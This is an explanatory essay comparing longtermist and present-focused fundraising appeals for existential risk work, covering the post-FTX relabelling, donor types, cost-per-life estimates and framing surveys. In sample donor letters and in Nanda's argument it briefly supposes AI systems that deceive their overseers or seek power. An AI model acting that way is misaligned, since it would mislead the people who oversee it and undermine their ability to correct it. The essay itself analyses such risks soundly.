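# Longtermist and non-longtermist appeals in fundraising for existential risk work

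## What are the two appeals, and which donors could they reach?

Existential risk work aims to prevent human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover. The dangers include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Fundraisers can argue for this work by pointing to the value of all the people who might live in future centuries, or to the danger to people alive now.

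Much of this fundraising takes place in and around effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and acts on them. People in the movement call the view behind the first argument longtermism. They promoted the word heavily in 2022, but in 2023 several of their organisations moved away from it, partly to include people who do not share the view. It is unclear how much money this change has brought in.

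### What the terms mean

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for this version of it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A longtermist in this sense can think that global poverty matters just as much.

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future matter most in our most important choices. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this view to choices such as how a society or an individual should spend money to do good. They claim that in those choices, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefit falls there. They define the far future as starting about 100 years after the decision. The claim depends on there being a very large number of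 future lives. In the most modest scenario they list, humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 100 trillion in total.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. In the standard treatment of the idea, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes four types. Humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach advanced technology in a badly and irreversibly flawed form, or do well and then ruin its prospects.

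A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. On its programme page *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes these as risks that "could endanger billions of people".

Bostrom illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and their descendants could live on Earth for another billion years. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Both wars are global catastrophes. The war that kills everyone is also an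 existential catastrophe, while the 99% war is one only if the survivors never recover.

Outside philosophy, people use the words more loosely. In a December 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. It defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. A foundation officer who knows the statute may therefore take "existential risk" to mean extinction, while a fundraiser who has read Bostrom means something broader.

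### One charity, three appeals

Imagine a charity that pays researchers to test whether AI systems deceive the people who oversee them. Its fundraiser could write to donors in longtermist terms:

> Thousands of generations could come after ours. If humanity loses control of advanced AI, they may never live. Your gift pays for researchers who catch deceptive AI systems early, and it protects everyone who could follow us.

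She could present the same work as catastrophe prevention:

> Like a pandemic or a nuclear war, advanced AI could kill billions of people. You and your family would be in danger too. Your gift pays for researchers who catch deceptive AI systems before they cause a disaster.

Or she could write about AI safety alone:

> Companies are building AI systems they do not fully understand. Your gift pays for independent researchers who test whether those systems deceive their users and makers.

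The charity would spend the money on the same researchers whichever letter raised it. The letter about later generations has a longtermist framing, which rests on the value of future generations or uses the word longtermism. The catastrophe letter and the AI safety letter have a non-longtermist framing, which rests on harm to people alive now or names only the specific risk. A donor to a catastrophe fund trusts its managers to choose between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, whereas a donor to an AI safety charity has already chosen AI.

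A fund's name may also differ from the argument it makes to donors. Managers could put the word "longtermism" on the website but write to donors about the danger to their own children, or they could pick a neutral name and ask donors to protect people who will live in a thousand years. Changing only the name would therefore test how donors respond to the word, but not how they would respond to a different argument.

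### How longtermism became a public label

For years, people doing this work mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, at first for the strong view, and gave it its weaker meaning in 2019. One reason he gave was that the weaker idea already appeals to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, and that longtermists would achieve most of what they wanted if the public accepted it. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, objected in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) that MacAskill had in effect picked the definition for marketing reasons. The charge has some basis, since MacAskill openly gave public appeal as a reason, but he has also said that he is more confident of the weaker claim.

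The word reached large donors and the general public in 2022. That February, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a philanthropic fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's team, which included MacAskill, planned to give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion by the end of the year, according to the entry *Future Fund* in the EA movement's online encyclopedia.

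MacAskill's book went on sale on 16 August. The *Media* page of his website lists a TIME cover story, a New Yorker profile and half a dozen long podcast interviews from that month. The public radio station WBUR ran the headline *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?*, which gives an idea of what a casual listener would have thought longtermism was about.

The publicity led directly to a request for money. Torres, in Salon, quotes a message in which MacAskill wrote that people often asked him what they could do, and that he was glad he could point them to a new Longtermism Fund.

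Some sympathetic readers found the label confusing even then. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in Slow Boring in 2022, the journalist Matthew Yglesias observed that the self-described longtermists who worked on AI were warning of extinction within 20 to 40 years. He saw this as a disputed claim about technology that required no unusual view about the far future. People disagree about whether he was right about the case for giving.

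FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its Future Fund, a prominent funder of longtermist work, had made about $100 million in grants in its nine months. The fund's team resigned in an open letter. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Charities that had counted on those grants now needed other donors, and the scandal had ended a major source of longtermist funding.

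The vocabulary changed over the following year. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, renamed its cause area from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The Longtermism Fund was also renamed. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy was advertising more than 20 jobs across a "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio".

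People inside the movement disagreed about the reason. In November 2023 Tom Barnes, in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, guessed that worries about public relations explained nearly all of it, and that the change would bring more donors and workers to the cause. Claire Zabel, who had led the renamed team, replied that she had drafted her own argument for the change in the summer of 2022, before FTX fell. She said she had since come to expect advanced AI sooner, which strengthened her preference for the newer term. A researcher at Giving What We Can also denied that public relations had driven its decision, and said the new name was meant to include donors who care about existential risk for any reason, longtermist or not.

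Another reply to Barnes suggested, as a compromise, dropping the word "longtermism" and talking about caring for future generations, which has warm associations and links to environmentalist and indigenous thought. That would still be a longtermist framing by the definitions above.

The labels later became narrower again. Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", partly because its staff wanted a name for what they supported. The organisation changed its own name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

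### The donors

A donor pool is a group of potential donors who come to the cause in a similar way and have similar reasons for giving. Five pools matter for existential risk work. The comments below on which appeal might suit each pool are expectations to check against evidence.

- Committed EA donors read the movement's forums, use its funds and often know the charities' staff. They have usually met the longtermist argument already, so a fundraiser gains little by hiding it from them. Many would give to the same work under any name.
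- Small donors outside EA give through a public fund or website, usually without personal advice. They arrive by way of a book, a news story or a video. Most have never met the movement's vocabulary: a post published alongside Barnes's cites a May 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which somewhere between 2.6% and 6.7% of Americans had heard of effective altruism. A letter to them has to explain "longtermism" or leave it out.
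- Technology founders and AI company staff may have seen the technology at first hand and hold views about it that owe nothing to philosophy. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana, is the best-known example. He and his wife Cari Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures, and according to *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Open Philanthropy worked closely with it and directed more than $4 billion to all causes from 2014. Further down the scale, a technical AI safety researcher who replied to Barnes wrote of not being a longtermist, and expected to find more such people among potential contributors.
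- Other wealthy individuals often rely on an adviser, who hears the appeal first and decides what to pass on. Their habits of giving may have little to do with either argument. Yglesias, in Slow Boring, mentions Stephen Schwarzman's $150 million for a building at Yale and Joanne Knight's $15 million for a deanship at Cornell in her late husband's name. He thinks that a rich person earns more social esteem from cheques like these than from a search for the best cause.
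- Established foundations have boards, written priorities and programmes that are already running. A programme officer for nuclear security or public health can perhaps fit "global catastrophic risk" into an existing budget. A grant in the name of people who will live in a million years would probably need a new one, and the board's consent.

The pools overlap. Good Ventures is a foundation, but its money comes from two people whose reasons shape its giving, so it belongs with the technology founders when we ask which appeal works. Gift sizes also differ enormously between the pools. A major donor gives about $100,000 a year or more, so it takes a thousand small donors giving $100 each to match even the smallest major donor. A name that pleases the public but puts off two or three major donors could easily lose money.

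### Additional money and displacement

Additional money is money that the cause would not have received under the other framing. A fund's accounts don't show how much of its money was additional, because they record only what it raised under the name it had, not what it would have raised that year under a different one.

Suppose a fund for AI safety charities raises $1,000,000 in a year under a longtermist name, then changes its name and raises $1,400,000 the next year. Suppose also that AI was in the news all that second year, and that the fund would have raised $1,200,000 under its old name. The fund then gained $200,000 from the new name, though its managers might credit the name with the full $400,000 increase.

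Some of that gain is displacement, the part of a donation that replaces money the same donor or another funder would have given to the same work anyway. Suppose $90,000 came from people who would otherwise have given it directly to other AI safety charities, and a large foundation cut its grants to the fund's charities by $60,000 because it saw they were better off.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Receipts under the new name | $1,400,000 |
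| Less: receipts in the same year had the old name stayed | $1,200,000 |
| Less: gifts that donors moved from other AI safety charities | $90,000 |
| Less: cuts by the large foundation | $60,000 |
| Additional money for AI safety | $50,000 |

The foundation's cut in the example is realistic. When the Longtermism Fund opened in 2022, the organisations behind it told donors that major funders would in many cases respond to its grants by giving less to the same recipients.

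Comparing receipts before and after the change can also understate the new name's effect. If the fund's receipts stay at $1,000,000, but a scandal would have cut them to $600,000 under the old name, the new name has saved the fund $400,000 before accounting for displacement. This could have happened in 2023, when the fall of FTX and a surge of public interest in AI pushed donations in opposite directions while organisations were changing their labels.

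Totals can also hide a change in who gives. A renamed fund might lose $300,000 from committed longtermists and gain $300,000 from people new to the cause. If the longtermists move their gifts to another AI safety fund, the cause gains $300,000 even though the renamed fund's total stays the same.

Displacement refers only to money for the same work. A donor who switches from malaria nets to AI safety adds money to AI safety but takes it from malaria nets. Yglesias, in Slow Boring, was reassured about this trade-off by a chart of EA funding by cause, which showed that funding for catastrophic risks had grown while funding for global health had not shrunk. The chart is weaker evidence than he suggests, because global health funding might have grown faster without the competition.

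The cleanest way to find the missing figure is to randomly assign similar people to receive different appeals, then track what they give, both to the charity and elsewhere. Organisations changed their names without such a test. Replying to Barnes in 2023, a member of Rethink Priorities knew of no empirical work that directly assessed whether the new approaches did better with the public, and added that the group's tests of messages for other organisations had often produced surprising results.

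## Does the case for giving hold without longtermism?

A fundraiser who writes only about the danger to people alive now implies that this danger is reason enough to give. Whether she is right depends on what she claims about existential risk work. She might claim that it deserves some money, that governments should spend far more on it, or that it is the best use of the next dollar for an impartial donor, who values everyone's life equally wherever they live. People in EA have argued since at least 2018 about whether the danger to people alive now is reason enough, often without saying which claim they meant. Without longtermism, the first two claims are much stronger than the third.

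### A danger within our own lifetimes

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda argues that introductions to EA spend too long on moral philosophy. He thinks two estimates are enough to justify most of the movement's work on existential risk ("x-risk"): at least a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological disaster does. Nanda works on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this. He cares somewhat more about people alive today than about people in the near future, and much more than about people in the distant future. He does not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thinks this makes almost no difference to what he ought to do.

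Nanda bases his case for the AI figure on the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence under severe constraints, such as the size of the birth canal, so engineers may well produce something more intelligent. They find it hard to specify exactly what such a system should aim for, and a system that can plan and understands power may have reason to acquire it. His own estimate of the risk is 10–20%. For the biological figure, he points to laboratories that try to make bird flu spread between people and to DNA companies that might not stop a customer from ordering smallpox. He has thought about this risk much less and offers 0.1% as a reasonable lower bound.

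To decide how to respond to these risks, Nanda looks for places where one person's effort could have an enormous effect. Most of the biggest changes in history came from new technologies, and he thinks AI and synthetic biology stand out among those still at an early stage. He also thinks it makes sense to work hard to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. We already expect the chance of a bridge or plane failing to be far below 0.1%.

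With 8 billion people alive, Nanda's minimum figure of a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 1.6 million a year if spread over 50 years. His minimum of a 0.1% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic amounts to 160,000 a year over the same period. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025). On Nanda's minimum figures, AI would therefore cause more deaths a year in expectation than malaria does, and engineered pandemics would cause fewer.

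Nanda does not estimate how many of these deaths a given sum of money would prevent. He also accepts that someone could share his estimates and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a similar case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), based on how soon a disaster could happen. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 could therefore die from it, along with everyone they know. He adds that the average biosecurity or nuclear project also aims to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years. He therefore sees no need to begin by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

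Alexander also asked whether a longtermist and a thoughtful person with shorter horizons would ever choose differently. Suppose we could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive today, but a longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war. Alexander had to invent a guaranteed way to lift a billion people out of poverty to make the two options equal for the first person, and he thought real choices rarely look like this.

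These arguments still support the claim that the work deserves some money. A donor needs to believe that the danger over the next few decades is around 1% or higher and that at least some of the people working on it can reduce it, and neither belief concerns the far future.

### What governments should spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate the cost of the work and compare it with the benefit. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%,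 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then list measures the U.S. government could fund, including prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

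American agencies judge whether safety measures are worth their cost by using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of that range.

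| Step in Shulman and Thornley's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of dying in one | at least 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
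| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the fall in risk. If the risk falls by that much, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

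The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. The paper defends this figure with a thought experiment in which, across an enormous number of worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may be so, but it is a judgement. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

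The case for measures against pandemics has stronger evidence behind it, because pandemics like COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A programme that lowered the yearly risk of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to cost.

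Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives future generations no weight at all in his main calculations. His starting point is a formula for the share of income, *s*, that a society of selfish people should spend on reducing the risk:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

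Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and an American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 of them. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income. In his fuller model, Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP.

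Jones's 1% is cautious compared with a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Such surveys deserve limited trust, since Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers in an earlier one. Jones had no data on how well mitigation spending works, so he tried a wide range of values. He found that mitigation is not worth funding when the risk is low and the spending achieves little.

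Even so, the claim about governments holds without longtermism, under the assumptions governments ordinarily use. Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that governments cannot rely on the longtermist argument at all. Under that argument, losing future generations would be so great a loss that a government should tax its citizens very heavily and cut their pensions and medical care for even a tiny reduction in existential risk, but voters would soon remove a government that did this.

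### The cost of saving one life

Existential risk work must save lives at a lower cost to justify a private donation than to justify government spending. The U.S. government will pay millions of dollars to save one citizen, because that is what its citizens would pay for their own safety. An impartial donor can save a child in Africa for a few thousand dollars. GiveWell estimates that the programmes it funded between 2022 and 2024 saved one life for every $3,500 spent on vitamin A supplements, $4,000 on malaria medicine, $4,500 on cash incentives for vaccination, or $5,500 on malaria nets.

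To compare existential risk work with these, we can divide its cost by the expected number of living people it saves:

cost per present life saved = cost ÷ (reduction in risk × people alive)

Suppose a programme of AI safety research costs $1 billion and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4.99%, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation. That works out to $1,250 per life, about a third of GiveWell's lowest figure for the cost of saving a life.

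Telling a donor that the programme "reduces the risk by 1%" is ambiguous. It could mean that the risk falls from 5% to 4%, which would save a life for $12.50, or that it falls by a hundredth of its size, from 5% to 4.95%, which would make the cost $250 per life.

We know least about the reduction in risk, so it makes sense to vary it by factors of ten. The last column counts only the 330 million Americans among the people saved.

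| Reduction in extinction risk for $1 billion | Present lives saved | Cost per present life | Cost per American life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | $125 | about $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | about $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | about $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 | about $3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1,250,000 | about $30 million |

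Spending $1 billion has to reduce the risk by between 1 in 44,000 and 1 in 28,000 to match GiveWell's charities. A reduction of 1 in a million is enough to justify the same spending by the U.S. government, if it values a life at $7 million and before discounting. Between these thresholds is a wide range in which a government should fund the work for its own citizens' sake, while an impartial donor who counts only people alive today should buy malaria nets instead.

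Shulman and Thornley's programme falls in that band. It would save at least 5 million people worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the cost falls to $16,000 each, still about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. But most of the money goes to biodefence and the wastewater network. They allow no more than $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which could be far better value than the programme's average.

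Donors can also fund advocacy for the programme instead of the programme itself. If each donated dollar led the government to spend $50 on the programme, the donor's own cost per life would fall from $80,000 to $1,600. The lower figure assumes the campaign succeeds and leaves out whatever good the government would otherwise have done with the money.

Alexander's post contains a version of the same calculation. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the kind of charity GiveWell recommends. Existential risk work therefore matches those charities if $30 million buys at least a one-in-a-million chance. Alexander thought it could probably buy a good deal more, but he did not explain why.

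### Lifland's comparison with other charities

In August 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, questioned that step. He found it suspicious that the priority should be exactly the same whether or not one cares about future people. He did not dispute that society should spend more on existential risk, but he asked whether someone choosing a career or a donation would still put it first if only people alive today counted, and he made rough estimates for the alternatives.

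| Type of work | Lifland's cost per present human life, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The AI figure came from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion, and a total risk of 10%. He read the 1% as a hundredth of that risk, which is 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million lives.

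In Lifland's table, AI work saves a life for a twelfth of the cost of global health work. Taken at face value, this supports the people he was criticising, and Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to the cause, made roughly this point on Twitter. Lifland still called the costs approximately equal, because he thought such rough estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

He had good reason for doubt. The published estimate for biological risk implies about $104,000 per life saved, but he used $1,000 instead because the estimate's source called it conservative and because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. With the original number, biological work would cost over 20 times as much per life saved as global health. The range for existential risk in general came from a proposal for what a new fund should be willing to pay. One reader objected that a fund can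 announce a price even if no one has a project to offer at that price.

Lifland also answered Alexander's figure of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction, which is equivalent to $3 billion for a 1 in 10,000 reduction. The proposed fund hoped to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for a reduction of that size, so Alexander's break-even price was only three times the top of its range. Nobody can estimate these risks accurately enough to be sure of achieving the reduction for less than the break-even price.

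Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with most of this but thought that returns would fall as spending grew. The first billion dollars spent on reducing existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but he expected tens of billions to follow over the next few decades. He guessed that returns on this larger total, which donations made now add to, were 10 to 100 times lower. Applied to Lifland's $375 per life, his guess puts the cost of saving the next life from AI between $3,750 and $37,500. AI work is as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities at the bottom of that range and less cost-effective above it. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, also thought that money would reduce AI risk much less than 80,000 Hours had assumed.

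Others thought the comparison left out benefits. Work on vaccines for a future pandemic also helps against diseases that pose no extinction risk, and one reader cited an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines had saved nearly 20 million lives. These benefits strengthen the case for biosecurity more than the case for AI safety.

Counting animal suffering weakens the non-longtermist case for giving to existential risk work. Lifland's $450 figure depends on how much weight a chicken's suffering gets relative to a human's, and some readers thought his weight was far too low. One suggested that campaigns against factory farming might be 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as existential risk work if future people do not count. A donor who accepts this has a strong reason to fund those campaigns first.

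Alexander replied that Lifland was answering a question most people never ask, and that someone choosing between helping prevent the death of everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages will not decide by calculation. This describes many donors well and explains why the appeal might work, but it doesn't show that an impartial donor who does make the calculation should give to AI safety.

Alexander also said he thought extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Even this modest concern for the future greatly strengthens the case for giving. Todd guessed that putting existential risk first required valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. Suppose a donor thinks losing all future generations would be ten times as bad as the death of everyone alive. A project that costs $12,500 per present life then costs about $1,100 for the equivalent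 of one life, which easily beats GiveWell's charities. The donor doesn't have to assume anything close to the 100 trillion future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's modest scenario. Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest to leave out concern for the future when recruiting people to the work.

Existential risk work may be the best use of an impartial donor's next dollar even without longtermism, but nobody has shown that it is. Each further $1 billion would have to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 44,000, and the donor would have to give little weight to animals.

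### How much discounting and person-affecting views matter

The formula above gives a death in 30 years the same weight as a death today, and an old person's death the same weight as a child's. It also assumes that the people alive when disaster strikes will be the people alive now. A sceptical donor could object to any of these assumptions.

Discounting future benefits does limited damage to the case for giving if the danger is close. At 7% a year, the highest rate that Shulman and Thornley use, a benefit loses about half its value over ten years and about seven-eighths over 30. At 3%, it loses about a quarter over ten years and nearly 60% over 30. Even at 3%, a life saved in 500 years counts for less than a millionth of a life saved today. A donor who discounts lives at these rates has rejected the longtermist argument, but she can still worry about AI in the 2030s.

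On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Making people happy is good, but creating more happy people has little or no value. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it kills everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Gregory Lewis, 2018) estimates how much it would cost to save a year of life by reducing extinction risk. The average person was 38 and could expect to live to about 70, so if all 7.6 billion people died immediately, they would lose 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed an extinction risk of 1% spread evenly over the century, and supposed that $1 billion would reduce a single year's share of that risk by a hundredth. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

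That is about $300,000 for a person with 32.5 years left to live. Lewis concluded that the work was still a good buy compared with additional healthcare spending in rich countries, but was unlikely to be the best available. One of his readers instead assumed a 1-in-10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research could reduce that chance by a hundredth, which works out to $125 per life.

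The two results differ by a factor of more than 2,000, almost entirely because of how much risk each person thought $1 billion would remove, about 1 in a million for Lewis and 1 in 1,000 for his reader. Lewis expected most disagreement about his result to be over how much risk the money would remove. Population ethics cannot explain the gap, because both calculations counted only people living now or in the near future.

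Some person-affecting views count only people who exist now. A catastrophe in 2100 would kill few of them, so these views give much more weight to a danger in the next ten or twenty years. Others count anyone who will exist whatever we do, so a disaster in 100 years would still have billions of victims. Still others count future misery against an outcome but do not count future happiness in its favour, so someone who accepts such a view may doubt that humanity's survival is good at all.

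Age also matters. The children whom GiveWell's charities save are mostly under five and might each gain 60 years, nearly twice as many as the average victim of extinction would lose. If the catastrophe came in ten years, around a fifth of the lost years would belong to people not yet born, judging by Shulman and Thornley's figure for Americans. Applying both corrections and a 7% discount rate over ten years raises the cost of existential risk work about fivefold, from $1,250 in the worked example to nearly $6,000, slightly more than GiveWell's figure for nets. Existential risk work then loses its clear advantage and the two are roughly equal, but the fivefold change is still smaller than a single step in the table of risk reductions.

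Leaving out future people also changes how the dangers compare. By Ord's estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century (10% against 0.1%). But a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, and if it killed 5 billion people, the expected deaths would be 250 million. A 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people gives 800 million expected deaths. The ratio falls from 100 to about three, so a donor who counts only the living has reason to give a larger share to nuclear security. She also has almost no reason to pay for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because the refuges would save hardly anyone alive today.

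### When concern for the living favours faster AI

Advanced AI might also cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most of us. Someone who cares only about people alive now has to weigh that against the danger, and could decide that too many people would die because of a delay. In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that non-longtermists who learned how important AI was would become accelerationists, people who want to develop it as fast as possible.

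Economists disagree widely about how much risk would be acceptable. Jones (2025), in a set of slides, considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. People who gain steadily from becoming richer would accept a 33% risk. If extra wealth matters less to people who are already comfortable, as he thinks likely, the limit falls to 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates, even these people would accept about 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

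Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a much lower limit on acceptable extinction risk. With a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, they would develop the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. They also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Bostrom has moved towards favouring speed when he considers only existing people. In a paper on the cost of delaying space colonisation, Bostrom (2003) told standard utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed, and thought that utilitarians with person-affecting views should accept a modified version of that conclusion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his models, which account for progress on safety over time, going ahead is often the better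 choice despite a high probability of catastrophe. He warns in his online post of the paper that other important factors would affect the best timing all things considered. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who greatly admires Bostrom's earlier work, calls acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances.

These results matter most to charities that want to slow AI down. A donor who hopes that AI will cure her cancer can still fund researchers who test AI systems for deception, since their work makes it safer to wait for the cure. But if a charity asks her to support a 30-year pause, she may reasonably object that she would die before it ended.

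## Which descriptions do people like in surveys?

Some donors will decide whether to read further from a name or a single sentence on a website. When organisations moved away from the word "longtermism" in 2023, they had almost no public data on how people responded to such descriptions. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, which reports three pilot studies of the American and British public.

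The data came late partly because no single organisation would pay for it. Charities often hired Rethink Priorities to test their own adverts and names, but none of them needed a broad comparison, even though many would have found it somewhat useful. Rethink Priorities therefore asked for money on Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public. One donor worried in the comments on *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc* that people would treat the results as too conclusive. Open Philanthropy added $88,240.

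In all three studies, people rated each item on a 7-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", so 4 is neutral. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, education, politics and other characteristics. It did not ask anyone to donate.

### The word and the idea

Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 US adults into three groups to find out whether people dislike the word "longtermism" or the idea behind it. One group of 690 saw only names, such as "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction", and had to rate them without looking anything up. Another 696 saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both.

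Each description was a sentence or two long. Global catastrophic risk reduction was described as a field that tries to protect civilisation from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "dangerous technological developments". Existential risk reduction had an identical description. The description of longtermism presented it as the view that we should count it among our main moral concerns to make the distant future better, perhaps centuries or even millennia from now. The list also included effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, existential security and global priorities research. As a benchmark, the group added "positive action", a vaguely pleasant phrase it expected few people to object to.

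People liked most of the names less than the descriptions, apparently because more people were neutral when they saw only a name, perhaps because they didn't know what it meant. The meanings of "effective giving", "high impact giving" and "positive action" are easier to guess, and these terms did well without any explanation. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" came just behind the two giving terms. "Existential security" did rather badly, and "longtermism" did worse.

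People who read a description were warmer towards most of the items, but longtermism did poorly whether people saw the word, a description of the idea or both. When Rethink Priorities asked people for their most and least preferred items, more people chose longtermism as their least preferred than any other item, and fewer chose it as their most preferred. A fund that drops the word but still describes its purpose in longtermist terms would therefore probably remain less popular than one that names the dangers.

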